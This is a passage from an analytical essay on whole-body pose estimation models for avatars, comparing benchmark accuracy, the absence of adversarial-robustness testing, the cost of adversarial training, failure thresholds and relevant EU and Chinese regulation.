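| Hand4Whole | 3 datasets | no | 78 million | 104.1 | – |
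| OSX | 3 datasets | no | 312 million | 92.4 | 12.2 |
| OSX, fine-tuned | 3 datasets and UBody | yes | 312 million | 81.9 | 12.2 |
| SMPLer-X-H | 32 datasets, 4.5 million examples | yes | 662 million | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| CoEvoer | 3 datasets and UBody | yes | – | 51.6 | – |
| SMPLest-X-H | 40 datasets, 7.5 million examples | yes | 687 million | 51.1 | – |

After further fine-tuning, *SMPLest-X* reaches an error of 50.2 mm, less than half of Hand4Whole's. Unlike SMPLer-X, it does not crop the hands and face from the feature map, which improves its hand estimates.

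Zhao and colleagues came close with far less data. Their model, CoEvoer, exchanges information between the features of the torso, face and hands, and its error rises from 51.6 to 66.5 mm without that exchange. They did not compare it with SMPLest-X, which is slightly more accurate on the whole body but less accurate on the hands (31.8 mm against CoEvoer's 27.8) and the face (18.9 mm against 16.2).

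Much of the progress comes from training on images like those in the test. After training on ten datasets that apparently did not include UBody, SMPLer-X-H still had an error of 100.7 mm, hardly better than Hand4Whole. The much smaller SMPLer-X-B reached 64.8 mm after training on UBody alone. EHPS models improve quickly on the kinds of images in their training data and benchmarks, which so far have not included adversarial noise.

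Yang, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) trained the most accurate recent model, *SAM 3D Body*, on 7 million images. It controls a body model called the Momentum Human Rig instead of SMPL-X. They don't report a score on UBody, but its MPJPE on 3DPW is 54.8 mm, compared with 76.7 mm for SMPLer-X-H in the same table. Its listed outputs cover the body, hands and feet but not facial expression, so a talk-show avatar would probably need separate face tracking.

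SAM 3D Body takes several seconds per image, which is too slow for live use. *Fast SAM 3D Body* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cut this to about 65 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 graphics card, or roughly 15 frames per second, by processing the body and hand crops together and skipping a second pass that refines the pose.

Researchers have also begun to aim for steadiness over time. *ExMR* (2026) says that single-image models often produce jitter, and it combines their image features with information from neighbouring frames. Such a model might smooth out a brief attack, or it might carry the error forward into clean frames.

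### What accuracy papers mean by "robust"

"Robust" appears often in this literature, including in the full title of *SAM 3D Body*, but it refers to naturally difficult images. Zhao and colleagues use it to mean coping with hidden body parts and everyday photos. *Human4K* (2026), a paper on a new 4K dataset, describes recent methods as aiming for robustness under "challenging imaging conditions".

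Yang, Kukreja and colleagues used a vision-language model to search tens of millions of images for difficult cases, such as acrobatics, poor lighting and people partly hidden by objects. Staff then examined where the current pose model failed and wrote short descriptions of those failures to guide the next search. The team tested the finished model on 24 categories of difficult photo and compared its results with those of other models in a study with 7,800 participants.

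The effort improved accuracy on photos of upside-down bodies, where the model scored 78 for correctly placed body points, compared with 46 and 40 for two earlier models. But none of the 24 categories contains images altered by an attacker. Searching existing photos wouldn't supply any, so a team would have to generate them during training or testing.

The papers on CoEvoer, SMPLer-X and SMPLest-X don't report a test under attack in their main texts either. Cai and colleagues warn, in a short note on possible harm to society, that others could use their models for surveillance or to violate privacy. In that scenario the harm comes from using the model, and a person under surveillance might welcome noise that makes it fail.

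### Benchmarks reward clean accuracy

In their 2023 survey, Lan and colleagues list 13 standard datasets for 2D and 3D pose estimation. The metrics they give for these datasets all measure accuracy, and none compares a model's error before and after an attack.

EHPS research has kept this habit. *SMPLest-X* ranks models by their mean primary error, the average of their main errors on five datasets:

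mean primary error = (AGORA + EgoBody + UBody + 3DPW + EHF) / 5

SMPLest-X-H scores 58.9 mm and the best version of SMPLer-X scores 59.9 mm, so a team can claim a record with an improvement of 1 mm. The 17 mm that TBA adds to SMPLer-X-H's error on UBody is not counted in these scores.

This discourages defences that reduce accuracy on clean images even slightly. If a defence raised the fine-tuned SMPLest-X's error by 3%, from 50.2 to 51.7 mm, the model would fall behind CoEvoer on UBody. A paper proposing that defence would have to present it as a gain in security, and reviewers would have no standard table to check the gain against.

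The same pressure can lead researchers to remove parts that might help under attack. Yang, He and colleagues dropped SAM 3D Body's second pass, which feeds the estimated joint positions back into the model for correction, because removing it caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The pass may not help against adversarial noise either, but a benchmark of clean images can't show whether it does.

Accuracy on clean images is also a poor guide to how secure a model is. In the LatentStealth paper, SMPLer-X-B has a lower error than the smaller SMPLer-X-S on clean UBody images (50.75 mm against 57.23 mm), but a higher error under attack (106.97 mm against 98.24 mm). The comparison has the flaws described earlier, but it suggests that the model with the lower clean error could be the more vulnerable choice.

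Benchmark designers could change these incentives by adding a column for error under attack. The leaderboard for AGORA, a set of computer-generated crowd scenes, already does something similar for detection errors. It divides the mesh error by F1, a detection score that equals 1 when a system finds everyone and makes no false detections. SMPLest-X leads another model, AiOS, by 5.3 mm on mesh error alone, but by only 1.6 mm after this adjustment.

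Image-classification researchers have had such a ranking, RobustBench, since 2020. It tests models against a fixed set of strong attacks at fixed noise limits. The two EHPS attack papers don't seem to use the same settings even for FGSM, so a defence that looked good under one paper's settings might fail under the other's.

### How much would adversarial training cost?

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Adversarial training with k attack steps adds another pair of passes for each attack step:

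cost of adversarial training ≈ (k + 1) × cost of ordinary training

The largest SMPLest-X run made five passes over 10 million examples and took more than 2,600 GPU hours, or about a week on the team's 16 V100 cards. The middle columns of the table apply the formula to this run.

The last column gives the estimated compute for fine-tuning the finished model for five passes over UBody's 683,300 training examples, assuming the same time per example.

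| Attack steps | Full training (GPU hours) | Days on 16 cards | Fine-tuning on UBody (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 7 | 180 |
| 1 | 5,200 | 14 | 360 |
| 3 | 10,400 | 27 | 710 |
| 10 | 28,600 | 74 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 54,600 | 142 | 3,700 |

Full training with ten attack steps would occupy the 16 GPUs for two and a half months, and a university group may not have them for that long. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, this training would cost about $57,000. Fine-tuning with ten steps would cost about $4,000, which is little for a company that sells digital humans.

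These estimates could be too low. The formula predicts that a one-step adversarial pass takes twice as long as a clean one, but in the mesh-transfer study it probably took more than four times as long. Fine-tuning on UBody alone might also reduce accuracy on other footage, and the team would need several runs to find good settings. Even if these problems tripled the cost of ten-step fine-tuning, the total would be about $12,000.

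Teams already use comparable amounts of computing on accuracy experiments with uncertain benefits. *SMPLest-X* increased its training set from 7.5 to 10 million examples, which took about 800 more GPU hours, a 43% increase. The mean primary error rose slightly, from 58.9 to 59.9 mm. The experiment was reasonable, and it showed that adding more examples from the same datasets no longer helps much. But the same 800 hours would have been enough for fine-tuning with a three-step attack, so the computing required can't be the main reason nobody has published such a test.

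### When does a wrong pose become a security failure?

Researchers have not agreed on how many millimetres of error count as a failure for an EHPS model. The 90 mm threshold in *PoseExaminer* has no special meaning for an avatar.

The choice of threshold can decide which attack looks worse. Suppose two attacks both produce an average error of 60 mm, but the first causes 60 mm in every frame while the second causes 50 mm in 80% of the frames and 100 mm in the rest.

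| Failure threshold | Frames failed, first attack | Frames failed, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 100% | 20% |
| 90 mm | 0% | 20% |

Average errors can also make an attack look harmless. Under TBA, SMPLer-X-H has an error of 58.13 mm on UBody, about the same as SMPLer-X-S without an attack (57.23 mm). A service that runs SMPLer-X-S for its speed accepts an error of that size in every show. LatentStealth raises SMPLer-X-H's error to 88.60 mm, close to the 86.37 mm of OSX, a leading model in 2023.

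By this measure, an attack only sets accuracy back by a few years, but the average doesn't capture changes during a show. Viewers would notice an avatar that suddenly slumped, even though they get used to one that always holds its arms slightly too low.

A useful threshold must come from the people who use the avatars. A studio could show viewers clips with errors of different sizes and lengths, and record when they notice a fault or misread a gesture. Without such a test, a company can't say how much protection it needs. The test would cost much less than training a large model.

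### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their output. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It doesn't include entertainers' avatars, so this duty doesn't normally apply to pose estimation in a live show.

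The same model could fall under the duty if it were used for a different purpose. An exam-monitoring system that used body pose to detect cheating would be high-risk, and a system that inferred people's emotions from the expression parameters might be too. The Act's transparency rules are more relevant to ordinary digital humans. They require disclosure of deepfakes, for example, but don't set a standard for how well a pose model must withstand noise.

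The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of software and requires manufacturers to give digital products security that suits the risk. Avatar software sold in the EU could fall under it even if its only use is entertainment. The Act sets no limit on pose error, though, and a manufacturer could argue that protecting the camera feed is enough.

China's provisions on deep synthesis, in force since 2023, cover technology that generates or edits digital characters and require providers to have technical safeguards and emergency procedures. The 2025 labelling measures add a requirement for visible and embedded labels on AI-generated content. A camera-driven avatar service may well fall under these rules, but the rules concern content, identity and general security management. A provider could comply with them without testing its pose model against adversarial noise.

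### The case for spending little on defence

The strongest published attacks require access to both the video feed and the model's weights. Better passwords, encrypted links and a well-maintained studio computer protect against both adversarial noise and replaced video, while adversarial training protects only against noise. For a small studio with a limited budget, it therefore makes more sense to secure the feed first.

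Defences can also reduce quality in every show, including the great majority in which nobody attacks. If a defence stops an attack completely, it lowers the average error only when

share of frames under attack > error the defence adds / error the attack adds

By the earlier estimate, cleaning each frame with a VAE would add 6.46 mm of error. TBA adds 16.91 mm, so the attack would have to affect more than 38% of all frames before cleaning reduced the average error. For LatentStealth, which adds 47.38 mm, the threshold is 14%. No real service is likely to face attacks that often. However, this calculation gives every millimetre of error equal weight, and a broadcaster might accept a slightly less accurate avatar all year to prevent ten seconds of humiliating output.

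Developers have more urgent work fixing errors that occur without an attack. When the lower body is outside the picture, SAM 3D Body's mesh error is 92.87 mm, compared with 41.25 mm for photos taken from an ordinary viewpoint. Some of that error is in the legs, which the audience may never see. But this framing is routine in talk shows and other seated broadcasts, while no publicly reported avatar failure seems to have come from an attack on pose estimation.

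The argument is weaker where attackers can get the weights. *SMPLest-X* presents its trained models as ready-made parts for other systems, and Meta has openly released its SAM 3D Body model. Yang, He and colleagues made SAM 3D Body faster without changing any of its weights, so a product built on their version would run on weights that an attacker can download.

Errors matter more when the output moves something physical. Yang, He and colleagues used their system to control a humanoid robot with the movements of a person in front of a single camera. A 20 cm error in the estimated arm position makes an avatar look silly, but it could make a robot hit someone. The same model can serve both purposes, so a team that tests it only for entertainment may pass on a weakness to users who face much greater risks.
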